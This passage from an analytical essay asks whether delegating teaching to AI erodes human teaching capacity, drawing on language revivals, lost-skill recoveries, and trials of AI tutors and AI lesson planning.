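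Sustaining the language was harder. Children left the nests at five for schools that taught in English, and many soon lost what they had learned, so Māori communities began to open immersion schools in 1985. Those schools needed fluent speakers who could also teach mathematics or science, but few adults could do both. The number of nests fell after 1993. The share of Māori who said they could hold a conversation in the language fell from about 25% in the 1996 census to about 21% by 2013, as older speakers died faster than younger ones replaced them.

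The language also changed. Linguists compared recordings of Māori speakers born in the nineteenth century with those of modern elders and young adults, and found that pronunciation has moved towards that of New Zealand English. Māori speakers are the ones to judge whether this is a loss of quality. All living languages change, and most revivalists care more that children speak the language than that it stays pure.

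The nests support premise 2 because they could not have worked without the elders. They also show that a group has to produce a second generation of teachers before the first one dies. Forty years after the first nest opened, New Zealand had only partly done this.

### Losing professors compared with losing buildings

Cambodia lost its teachers, books and at least some of its buildings together, so we can't tell from that case which loss did the most harm. The economist Fabian Waldinger studied a setting in which universities lost scholars and buildings separately. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars, and about a decade later Allied bombs destroyed university buildings. Both losses varied widely between departments. Göttingen, for instance, lost more than half of its mathematicians, while many departments lost nobody. The bombing was not systematically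 heaviest in the places that had lost the most scholars.

In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria up to 1980. In the short run, losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's research output by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread between departments), while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. Bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly half a century after the scientists were dismissed. Waldinger attributes much of this persistence to recruitment, because departments that had lost their best people went on to appoint weaker ones.

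That study measures research output, which could be low for many reasons besides poor teaching. An earlier paper, *Quality Matters* (2010), deals more directly with who passes on skills. It examines doctoral students in mathematics whose departments lost eminent professors through the dismissals. Where the quality of the professors was one standard deviation higher, students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a leading journal and 10 percentage points more likely to become full professors.

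In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no sign that established scientists who kept their posts became less productive when their department lost good colleagues. The harm fell on students, so a university that judged the damage by the work of its remaining staff would have missed it.

The four-to-one ratio is only rough, because losing a tenth of the staff and losing a tenth of the buildings are not equivalent shocks. The dismissed scholars were also better than average, so the figures overstate the effect of losing staff at random. Every department in the study still had some professors, as well as colleagues and textbooks elsewhere in Europe, so Germany did not have to relearn physics. The studies do show that an institution can replace its equipment much more easily than the people who train the next generation. This makes teaching capacity a plausible bottleneck even in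 a rich country with its libraries intact.

### Recoveries without a living teacher

The Wampanoag people of Massachusetts had not spoken their language, Wôpanâak, for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag tribe, began to revive it in 1993. She had no speakers or recordings to learn from, but many documents survived. Missionaries and Native translators had published a complete Bible in the language in 1663, and Wampanoag people wrote deeds, wills and letters in it for generations afterward.

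The Wôpanâak Bible was especially useful, because anyone who knows what a verse means can work out what its words mean. Baird studied linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Kenneth Hale, an expert on endangered languages. The old spelling was inconsistent and left the pronunciation uncertain, so she and Hale compared Wôpanâak words with their counterparts in related Algonquian languages, some of which still have speakers. Because sounds correspond in regular ways across related languages, they could infer how a word had sounded and sometimes reconstruct one that no document contained.

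Baird completed her master's degree in 2000 and raised her youngest daughter with the language from birth, making her its first native speaker in over a hundred years. This took around a decade, and there are still few fluent speakers. Nobody can check how close the revived language is to the old one, because letters and scripture reveal little about jokes, tone of voice or how people talked to babies.

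No living person could have taught Baird to speak Wôpanâak. Hale, a human teacher, taught her linguistics, a related skill she could hardly have done without. Premise 2 therefore fails here, unless teachers of any skill count, which would make the premise almost trivial.

Stone tools are a second, less pure exception. In the mid-twentieth century, Don Crabtree, in Idaho, and François Bordes, a French archaeologist, each learned by experiment to make types of tools that nobody had made for thousands of years. They worked from finished tools and the waste left from making them. A discarded flake carries the mark of the blow that removed it, and a heap of flakes, put in order, shows much of the sequence in which the maker worked. Broken pieces also showed the maker's mistakes.

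Crabtree spent decades trying to reproduce the Folsom point, a thin American spearhead with a long groove down each face. In 1966 he published an account of his attempts, listing the many ways he had tried to remove the long flake that leaves the groove. More than one method can produce a convincing copy, so a modern knapper can match the object without knowing whether ancient knappers used the same technique.

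Flintknapping had not vanished everywhere. A few English workers still made gunflints, and early in the twentieth century Ishi, a Yahi man from California, had shown anthropologists how he made arrowheads. Their skills only partly overlapped with the lost ones. Almost anyone can learn the simplest part of the craft, as the beginners in Morgan and colleagues' experiment showed. Crabtree spent much of his life working out the difficult parts. He then ran summer schools, where students could learn in weeks techniques that had taken him years.

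A third case is Fogbank, the code name for a material the United States used in some of its nuclear warheads. It made the material in the 1980s and then stopped. When the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, needed more two decades later, it found that it had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who had worked on production had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave this account in a March 2009 report. The nuclear agency managed to make the material again, but the problems delayed the refurbishment of one type of warhead by a year and added nearly $70 million to its cost.

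The auditors put much of the blame on management. The agency recognised early that production might be difficult and drew up a plan to reduce the risk, but did not carry it out properly. Better preparation might have made the recovery cheaper, even with no more veterans to consult. "Almost all" also means that a few experienced people may have been left to help. Fogbank is therefore better evidence of the cost of losing practitioners than of a recovery without any.

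### What took the teacher's place

Baird had texts and related languages to work from. Crabtree had ancient tools to copy and plentiful stone, and he could see the result of each blow immediately. The warhead programme had trained scientists, some records and a federal budget. These resources replaced some of what a teacher would have provided, mainly a standard to aim at and a way to tell whether an attempt had met it. The result remained uncertain where the standard was hard to determine, as with the sound of Wôpanâak.

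Having time also made up for the lack of a teacher. Nobody depended on Crabtree's spearheads for food, so he could spend years failing. Cambodia had patients waiting and could not have asked its surviving readers to rediscover medicine, so it took whatever teachers it could get.

People have recovered lost skills from documents and objects, and Wôpanâak alone is enough to refute the claim that every recovery needed a living person who already had the skill. A weaker generalisation that fits all the cases better is that groups that restored a skill to large numbers of people within ten or fifteen years had teachers who already possessed it, even if those teachers were elderly, foreign or untrained. Recoveries without such teachers involved few learners, and took either a long time or a lot of money per learner. In the language and stone-tool cases, the pioneers also began teaching as soon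 as they could, and the skill spread from them to others through ordinary teaching.

The evidence comes from a handful of cases that historians and linguists found interesting, and comparing recoveries with and without teachers is not a fair test of how much teachers help. A group that still has teachers has usually lost its skill more recently and less completely, so it would probably recover sooner anyway. Selection also biases the comparison in the other direction. Successful revivals attract books and prizes, while people who tried to rebuild a craft from its remains and gave up seldom leave a record, so recovery without a teacher may be rarer than a list of famous examples suggests.

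In these cases, someone else still had the skill or one close to it, an advantage that a society might lack if it had to relearn skills after delegating its training to AI. Cambodia could call on Vietnamese doctors and Soviet engineers, and Baird could compare her documents with languages that people still spoke. A single hospital or country that had delegated its training to AI could borrow teachers in the same way, but if most of the world had done so at about the same time, there would be far fewer teachers to borrow, and a country trying to relearn a skill would be closer to Crabtree's position than to Cambodia's.

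## AI tutors in schools and how well pupils learn from them

By late 2026 schools had delegated very little classroom teaching to AI. Premise 3, that delegating teaching to AI erodes human teaching capacity, is therefore mostly a claim about what would happen if schools delegated much more. The trials of AI tutors matter because good results would give schools a reason to do that.

### How much teaching schools have handed over

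Alpha School, a network of American private schools, has gone furthest with AI tutoring. Its pupils study core subjects with AI-supported software for two hours a day and spend the rest of the day on other activities. Instead of traditional teachers, they have adults called "guides" who motivate them. Krudy and Miller reported in *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?* (Newsweek, November 2026) that the network had 46 schools, out of roughly 130,000 in the country. An online charter school in Arizona also uses Alpha's AI system, TimeBack, and some public schools in Texas are piloting it.

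Alpha claims to be in the top 1% of American schools for academic achievement, but nobody has independently verified its figures. Fees run as high as $75,000, so its pupils are not typical. Libby Hills, who advises the British government on AI in education, told Newsweek that the figures cover only part of a school year and are adjusted only for pupils' scores at the start of the autumn term. It is also unclear how much subject teaching the guides still do, and a guide who only encourages pupils gets no practice at explaining a topic such as fractions.

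Government schools in the United Arab Emirates introduced lessons about AI from kindergarten to Grade 12 in 2025–26, The National reports, but this scheme does not delegate teaching to AI. Gems Education, a private school company in Dubai, plans a soft launch of its AI-led GR8 School in January 2027. Pupils would use AI to study academic subjects at their own speed for up to two hours a day. The company's chief executive says the technology should augment teachers, while a director at another Dubai school expects AI to make some teaching posts redundant. South Korea brought AI textbooks into classrooms in March 2025, but its National Assembly stripped them of official textbook status that August.

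No one seems to have counted how many lessons AI teaches. The estimate of "very little" is based on how few schools are built around AI and how little many pupils elsewhere use their AI tutors.

### How an AI tutor works in a lesson

Hundreds of British secondary schools use Eedi, an online maths platform that sets multiple-choice questions with four options. Eedi links each wrong option to a particular misconception. A pupil who thinks 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, for example, has probably added the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately.

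In Eedi's trials of AI tutoring, a wrong answer opens a chat. The platform sends the AI model the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, and instructs it to ask guiding questions without giving the answer. If the pupil is adding fractions, for example, it might ask whether the total should be more or less than a half. The pupil then tries the same question again.

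People supplied much of the knowledge of how to teach the subject. According to Eedi's *Launched*, the company built and refined its bank of questions and misconceptions over nearly a decade of classroom use. The model turns that material into a conversation.

Other systems also choose what a pupil should practise next. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, describes one built for a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. It estimates a pupil's starting level, how good they could become and how fast they learn. After each problem, it updates these estimates using the number of serious attempts the pupil made and the quality of their conversation with the chatbot. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems and gives the pupil the first problem from the most promising sequence.

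All 770 pupils in the Taipei analysis had the chatbot. Half, chosen at random, also had the personalised sequence, while the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Pupils with the personalised sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The Hechinger Report notes that the pupils were volunteers and that those new to the programming language gained most. The trial is good evidence about how to design an AI tutor, but it did not compare one with a teacher.

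### AI drafts with a human tutor checking

Google and Eedi tested AI against human tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When they made a mistake, 91 of the pupils received only a written hint, while the other 74 got a tutoring session by text chat. The platform randomly assigned each session either to a human tutor or to Google's LearnLM model. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it.

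More than 90% of pupils corrected their mistake at the next attempt after either kind of tutoring, compared with 65% after a hint. The researchers used the first question of the next topic to test whether pupils could apply what they had learned. Pupils answered it correctly 66.2% of the time after a session with AI drafts, 60.7% after one with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint.

The AI drafts' 5.5-point lead over the human tutors has a 95% interval of −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the drafts may have been slightly worse. Pupils' answers to a question on the next topic are also weak evidence of what they will remember in a year. Google and Eedi, which ran the trial, would both benefit from a good result.

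One explanation for the gap is that the human tutors were in a hurry. They tended to identify the misconception and fix it as fast as possible, whereas the model asked pupils to explain their thinking. Eedi's *AI in Education #7* quotes a tutor who said the AI gave the kind of feedback they would like to give if they had more time.

A qualified teacher read every message in the trial, so the results cannot support the suggestion in *Research Notes*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, that AI can be a reliable instructor on its own. The tutors sent about three-quarters of the AI's drafts unchanged, and a later review found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. But 44% of the tutors' edits changed the pace of the conversation, often because the model kept questioning a pupil who had already understood and wanted to move on. Without a tutor to step in, some of those pupils might have given up.

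Eedi has since started a trial with 1,525 pupils, in which people again check every message. It first promised results for summer 2026, then for September, but none seem to be public yet. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes another trial of Eedi with about 5,900 pupils in 2026–27. In the longer term, Eedi plans for the AI to run conversations alone and alert a person when one goes off track. Tutors would then spend most of their time monitoring and rarely practise teaching outside the hardest cases.

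AI can also advise human tutors while they teach. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) summarises a trial in which live suggestions from an AI model raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by four percentage points. Pupils of the least experienced tutors gained most. This arrangement is the least likely to reduce teaching capacity, because the tutors keep practising and may improve.

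### AI beside a teacher

The best recent classroom trial is *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and the organisation Fab AI. It enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up. Teachers planned the lessons themselves after a day of training, which the comparison teachers also received.

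The Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the comparison classes on tests written by an outside organisation, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more, so the lessons may have widened the gap between strong and weak pupils. Teachers also said they had learned new ways to teach familiar topics, which suggests that using AI in the classroom does not necessarily weaken their skills.

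*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in Nigeria in which pupils used Microsoft's Copilot in after-school English sessions, guided by teachers. After six weeks, they scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than a comparison group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 higher in English alone. The comparison group had no after-school sessions, so part of the gain may have come from extra lessons with a teacher.

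The most favourable evidence for AI as a replacement for teachers comes from a Harvard physics course with 194 students. Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught students one lesson in class and another through an AI tutor, and randomised which lesson each student took in which format. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems instead of listening to a lecture, an approach known as active learning. Students learned about twice as much from the AI tutor, as measured by a test straight afterwards. But the experiment covered only two lessons, and the university had built the tutor for that course. Harvard undergraduates are also unusually good at studying without supervision.

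### What pupils keep when the AI is gone

A pupil who does well with an AI tutor can do badly without it. Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who also worked on the Taipei trial, studied this with other colleagues in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey practised maths in sessions that covered about 15% of their curriculum. One group could use an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4. A second had a guarded version that teachers helped design, which gave hints instead of answers. A third had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

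With the ordinary chatbot, pupils solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI. On a later test without AI, they scored 17% worse than that group, probably because many had used the chatbot to get answers. Pupils with the guarded tutor solved 127% more practice problems but did about as well on the test as pupils who had practised alone, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. The guardrails therefore prevented the harm without producing a lasting benefit. For both tutors, practice scores greatly overstated how much the AI had helped pupils learn.

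In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those who had used AI did better on a test taken without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

Outside experiments, many pupils seem to use AI to avoid effort. Krudy and Miller describe a study of more than 27,000 Chinese high-school students in which those using AI spent less time on homework and got better marks for it, but their exam results fell sharply. Results fell most among students who appeared to let AI do the work. About a fifth of the students benefited. If the students chose whether to use AI, other differences between them could explain some of these results.

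Pupils who let AI do their exercises are an example of never-skilling, and they would be poorly equipped to practise a skill, let alone teach it. The Turkish exam also resembles taking work back from AI on a very small scale, because pupils had to manage without a tool they had practised with. Those who had relied on it most freely did worse than if they had never had it.

### Many pupils barely use their tutors

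Pupils may not learn from an AI tutor that their school provides. For two years, Oreopoulos and Low followed pupils who were behind in maths at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Some grades had daily remedial sessions using Khan Academy, an online learning platform, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which was one click away on every exercise.

Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. The median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

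In a trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Earlier studies of Khan Academy without AI found about the same gain, so the trial offers no clear evidence that Khanmigo added anything. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, has called the tutor "a non-event" for many students. According to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he compared it to a teacher who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for pupils to ask for help. Khan Academy has since redesigned its software so that Khanmigo starts automatically.

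Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less in a Stanford study covered by Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). The goal was for pupils to use the tutor for an hour a week. In one school district, they averaged about two minutes a week alone and three with a helper beside them. In another, they averaged about five minutes alone and almost ten with a helper. Many never logged on, and those who did tended to be stronger pupils already.

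Stronger supervision can have a much larger effect. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports on an Indian trial of Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Organised support in school raised use from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. The high use of Gemini in Sierra Leone fits this pattern, because teachers there built it into their lessons.

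Pupils' reluctance slows delegation, since schools still need adults to get pupils working. This only partly protects teaching capacity, because an adult can keep a class on task without knowing how to explain the subject or spot a misconception. Alpha's guides are an early version of that role. Better software may also overcome some of the reluctance. In a second Tennessee experiment, described in a Chalkbeat newsletter, an AI tutor appeared without pupils asking for it, and they had to answer correctly before moving on. They answered more accurately, although the benefit a week later was small and uncertain.

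### What the comparisons leave out

The trials compared AI tutors with very different things, as the table shows.

| Trial | AI model or tutor | What the comparison group had |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (Eedi and Google) | LearnLM, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash | A human tutor by chat, or written hints |
| Harvard (Kestin and colleagues) | GPT-4 | An active-learning class |
| Nigeria (World Bank) | Copilot, running GPT-4 | No after-school sessions |
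| Sierra Leone (*Teaching with Gemini*) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Ordinary maths lessons |
| Taipei (Chung and colleagues) | A chatbot, with problems written by GPT-4o and Claude | The same chatbot and a fixed order of problems |
| Turkey (Bastani and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Practice without AI |
| Tennessee (Oreopoulos and Low) | Khanmigo, launched on GPT-4 in 2023 | Teacher-led practice and other maths software |

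Only the British and Harvard trials directly compared AI tutoring with a person teaching similar material. In the British trial a person checked every message, and at Harvard the comparison lasted two lessons. None of the seven trials measured how pupils do after a year or more with AI as their main instructor, which a school would need to know before replacing its teachers. The trials also used older models than the best ones available in late 2026, so a trial today might find larger benefits.

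There is also little evidence from subjects other than maths and programming. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) presents what its authors believe is the first randomised trial of an AI tutor built to help pupils with written exam answers in science. Maths suits an AI tutor because questions have definite answers and wrong answers fall into known types. The Eedi and Google researchers say their results are weak evidence about subjects such as history or literature. They are even weaker evidence about bedside nursing, where a learner often cannot tell whether a judgement was right.

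### Better results with fewer teachers

If later trials remove these doubts and show that pupils learn more from AI than from most teachers, schools would have a strong reason to delegate teaching to it. They already have a financial reason. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of the Khanmigo programme at about $15 per pupil per year. Intensive human tutoring produces gains about four times as large on average, but it often costs several thousand dollars, more than a hundred times as much.

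Test scores can't answer the worry about teaching capacity, because they measure what pupils have learned, not how many people could teach them. Eedi employs about 25 tutors, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer 'Reliable' Instruction, Study Finds* (2026). Eedi's trial suggested that tutors can handle more conversations at once when AI drafts the messages. If each tutor could handle four times as many (an invented figure), Eedi could serve the same pupils with six or seven tutors, or keep all 25 and reach four times as many pupils. Pupils' results could improve equally in both cases, though far fewer people would be practising tutoring in the first.

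An AI tutor reduces teaching capacity only if it replaces someone who would otherwise have taught. Most children have never had a private tutor, and qualified teachers are scarce in rural Sierra Leone, so much AI tutoring may not replace anyone. The risk is greater where AI takes over lessons that a teacher would otherwise give, as at Alpha.

Good AI tutoring could increase the number of people available to teach in an emergency. Cambodia reopened its primary schools with adults who could read but had never taught. If a population had learned more mathematics from AI, more adults would know the subject well enough to be called on, but they might never have watched a person explain it to a beginner. If new teachers partly copy the teachers they had as children, as may have happened in Cambodia, people taught mainly by software would have much less to copy.

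## AI-written lessons and what teachers stop practising

Most teachers who use AI still teach their own classes and delegate only some of the planning and marking. If teachers learn to teach partly by planning and marking, Premise 3 could be true even in a school where every teacher has kept their job.

### Knowing a subject and knowing how to teach it

Lee Shulman, an American educational psychologist, introduced the idea of pedagogical content knowledge in the mid-1980s because he thought research on teaching paid too little attention to subject matter. Any mathematician can add 1/2 and 1/3, but a good primary teacher also has a picture or question ready to make a pupil who answers 2/5 doubt that answer. Shulman described a cycle in which teachers work out what an idea involves, turn it into examples and tasks, teach it, find out what pupils understood, and begin the next attempt knowing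 more.

In 2013, Philip Sadler and colleagues tested whether pupils learn more when their teachers know which mistakes pupils commonly make. They asked 181 American science teachers to take a multiple-choice test and predict pupils' most common wrong answer to each question. Where one wrong answer was especially popular, pupils learned more from teachers who had predicted it than from teachers who knew only the right answer.

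Studies disagree about when teachers acquire this knowledge. In a 1999 book, Liping Ma compared primary teachers in China and the United States. All 72 Chinese teachers worked out 1¾ ÷ ½ correctly, but fewer than half of the 23 Americans did. Chinese trainees could do the calculation too, but they lacked the experienced teachers' grasp of why it works, so Ma concluded that this understanding had developed on the job. In a 2013 study of German maths teachers, Thilo Kleickmann and colleagues found the largest differences between people starting and finishing their training, while experienced teachers knew little more than new ones. If the German pattern holds elsewhere, an AI system that plans a trainee's lessons threatens teaching capacity more than one that plans a veteran's.

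### One lesson on fractions

Suppose a new teacher is planning a first lesson on adding 1/2 and 1/3. She draws two circles, cuts one into halves and the other into thirds, and shades one piece of each. In class, a third of the pupils answer 2/5. Her drawing contributed to the mistake because it shows five pieces, two of them shaded.

That evening she marks the exercise books and finds that a few pupils made a different mistake. They wrote 2/6 because they changed both fractions to sixths but left the top numbers alone. The next year she draws a single bar with six equal parts. Before anyone calculates, she asks whether the answer could be less than a half, which rules out both 2/5 and 2/6.

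| Step | What the teacher can learn | What changes with an AI planner and marker |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the picture | How a beginner might misread it | The AI chooses, and the teacher approves or edits |
| Teaching the lesson | That pupils count the pieces | Nothing, as the teacher still sees the lesson go wrong |
| Marking the books | That 2/5 and 2/6 come from different mistakes | The AI marks, and the teacher may read a summary |
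| Revising the lesson | Which picture and question work better | The AI can rewrite the plan, but the teacher has to judge whether it is better |

AI can already do much of the lesson preparation in one-to-one tutoring. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The AI tutors used each student's mistakes on a first test to decide what to teach, then planned the lesson and wrote the practice problems.

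A teacher who didn't choose the circles has less reason to suspect them when pupils answer 2/5. If she also hasn't marked the books, she may never notice the 2/6. But AI could also help her learn. An AI planner might warn her about the circles beforehand, and an AI summary of the marking might reveal a pattern she would miss when tired. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026) cites research in which teachers planning with AI used it to improve their own understanding of the concepts. What she learns probably depends on whether she studies the plan or just teaches from it.

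### Packaged lessons before AI

Michael Apple, an American education theorist, raised a similar worry in the early 1980s about commercial curriculum packages, which came with objectives, worksheets, tests and often a script for the teacher. He borrowed from Harry Braverman's account of factory work, in which managers take over the planning and leave workers to carry it out. Apple argued that teachers who no longer set goals or designed lessons would lose the ability to do so, and would become managers of other people's materials. *You Don't Have to Be a Teacher to Teach This Unit*, an article he wrote with Susan Jungck in 1990, is about a packaged course on computers.

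Studies of scripted lessons have mostly found that pupils benefit. Bridge, a chain of low-cost private schools in Kenya, gave its teachers word-for-word lessons on tablets. Guillaume Gray-Lobe, Michael Kremer and colleagues compared pupils who won a scholarship lottery with those who lost, and found that two years at Bridge added almost an extra year of learning in primary school. Bridge also supervised its teachers closely, so the scripts may explain only part of the gain. In a 2018 review of teachers' guides from 13 countries, Benjamin Piper and colleagues found that guides helped pupils, but heavily scripted ones helped somewhat less than simpler ones.

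Apple was worried about teachers' skills, and these studies measured pupils' learning, so their results don't refute him. Sheila Valencia and colleagues came closer to testing his claim by following four new American teachers of reading for three years. They reported in 2006 that the teachers who began with the weakest knowledge and had the most prescriptive materials learned least about adapting their lessons. With only four teachers, nobody can separate the effect of the materials from the effect of weak initial knowledge.

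Ma's findings about Chinese teachers count against Apple's argument. The teachers taught from standard textbooks, yet knew their subject deeply. Ma reports that they studied the textbooks closely, discussed them with colleagues and asked why the textbooks used each example. Teachers who use someone else's lessons therefore need not lose their skills if they have the time and a reason to study those lessons closely.

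### What teachers delegate to AI

In the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, about 36% on average said they had used AI in their work. The share was around three-quarters in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and under a fifth in France and Japan. Nearly two-thirds of the users had asked AI for lesson plans or activities, and about a quarter had used it to assess or mark pupils' work. These figures are two years old and don't measure how much of each lesson the teachers delegated.

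For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan. Nine accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson planning, but none let AI draft the learning objectives. Those who would accept AI marking insisted on giving the model a rubric or marking criteria. Farooq and colleagues conclude that teachers delegate part of a task when they can check the result against an outside standard, such as a textbook or rubric. Some government-school teachers refused to let AI mark quizzes even with an answer key, because they expected pupils to look for signs of the teacher's own effort.

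This pattern protects teachers' authority over lessons better than it protects their skill. Farooq and colleagues found that checking a plan takes subject knowledge and time, and that private schools gave teachers more support for it than government schools did. A rubric can show that 2/5 is wrong, but it won't necessarily show that the circles caused the mistake. Teachers who learned to plan before they had AI can probably spot a misleading picture in a draft, but those who come after them may have had much less practice at choosing pictures.

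The best trial of AI lesson planning, reported in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024), followed 259 science teachers at 68 schools in England for ten weeks. The trial randomly assigned each school's teachers, as a group, either to use ChatGPT for planning or to avoid generative AI. In the second half of the trial, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing the lessons in the study, compared with 81.5 minutes in the other group, a saving of 31%. A panel of experts who didn't know which group had produced the materials found no evidence of a difference in quality.

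Teachers in the trial delegated only a modest amount to ChatGPT, typically one or two activities in a lesson, such as a quiz. NFER, the research foundation that ran the trial, says they used it for about a third of their science lessons. They also reported spending some of the saved time on other planning and teaching. They used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so teachers today could delegate much more of each lesson.

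Other comparisons of AI and human plans have had mixed results on quality. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) cites a five-week maths experiment in which pupils made similar gains whether ChatGPT or teachers wrote the plans. *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026) summarises research on music lessons in which raters struggled to tell which plans were AI-written but scored the human ones higher.

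Doucet (2026), in *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education*, a report for an international federation of teachers' unions, doubts that the time saved is purely a benefit. Doucet cites research by the Alberta Teachers' Association in which teachers said they did less original design and spent more time fixing AI output. Doucet argues that some of the lost design time may be when teachers develop their judgement. Unions have an interest in this conclusion, and the Alberta research relies on teachers' accounts of their work and did not measure how well they could plan.

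### Live suggestions for human tutors

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial of live suggestions that Oreopoulos and Low summarise. The trial involved 783 tutors at an American company that teaches maths by text chat. About half the tutors, chosen at random, had a button that produced three suggested replies to a pupil's mistake. They could edit a suggestion, ask for a new one or ignore it. To make the suggestions resemble expert teaching, the researchers had recorded experienced teachers thinking aloud and turned their reasoning into instructions for the model.

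The trial lasted about seven weeks and covered 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6. The pass rate on the short test of a session's topic rose four points, from 62% to 66%, and for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors it rose from 56% to 65%. Tutors with the button also asked pupils to explain their reasoning about 10% more often and gave less generic praise. The button had no significant effect on end-of-year test scores, possibly because most pupils had few sessions with these tutors.

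Wang and colleagues say that the tool builds tutors' skills, but they measured its effects only while tutors had it. They left it to future work to test whether novices retain those skills. The tutors still got plenty of unaided practice. Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool in a session raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points, whereas having access to it raised the rate by 4. That implies tutors used it in a little under a third of sessions (4/14 ≈ 29%) and taught the rest without it.

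The tool's low price may be a greater threat to teaching capacity. It cost about $20 per tutor per year, while a coaching programme costs at least $4,800 per teacher. If a school dropped coaching to save money, its best teachers would also stop getting practice at training new ones.

### No one has tested for lost skill

No published study appears to have measured whether teachers who delegate planning or marking get worse at it, or whether trainees who learned to plan with AI can plan equally well without it. *GenAITEd Ghana* summarises studies in which teachers and trainees produced better lesson designs after guided work with AI, though the gains could fade once the guidance ended. But better designs made with AI don't show how well the same people could design lessons without it.

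Evidence from other groups is only suggestive. *With a Thermomix You Lose the Ability to Cook* (2026) cites an experiment in which novice writers revised AI drafts more superficially than their own. This gives some reason to doubt that editing AI lesson plans is as good practice as writing them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that one tutor in the British trial, where tutors checked an AI model's messages, admitted to "being disappointed" when a session came without AI suggestions. That tutor may have come to depend on the suggestions, or may just have liked them.

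Researchers could measure whether teachers lose skill when they plan lessons with AI. In *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026), 72 tutors took a test before and after a short lesson on finding out what a student already knows, and their average score rose from 0.76 to 0.87 out of 1. A trial could randomly assign trainees to plan with or without AI for a year, then ask them all to plan a fractions lesson and explain some wrong answers unaided. The lesson-planning trials haven't done this. A newer trial tests Aila, an AI planner from Oak National Academy, a publicly funded provider of lesson materials in England. EEF's *New trial will find out if Oak's AI-powered lesson planning tool can reduce workload while maintaining quality* gave autumn 2026 as the date for results on preparation time and the quality of materials, but did not mention teachers' own skill.

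### Teaching what AI teaches well

AI may also influence which subjects schools teach. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, models a planner who divides pupils' time *T* between two skills. Skill A, such as routine coding, is one that AI helps to teach but can also do at work. Skill B, such as negotiation, is less open to both. The planner chooses the time for A, *t*, to maximise

p_A f_A(t, K) + p_B f_B(T − t, K)

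Here f_A and f_B are the amounts of each skill pupils gain, p_A and p_B are the values the planner places on them, and *K* is the amount of AI in the economy, which also determines how much AI schools have. A "naive" planner keeps using the wages from before AI spread, while an "informed" planner uses the wages pupils will earn.

Peterson assumes that more AI raises the return on teaching time more for A than for B, that it lowers the wage for A but not for B, and that the wage effect is stronger than the teaching effect. As AI spreads, the naive planner therefore gives A more time while the informed planner gives it less, so the gap between their allocations keeps growing.

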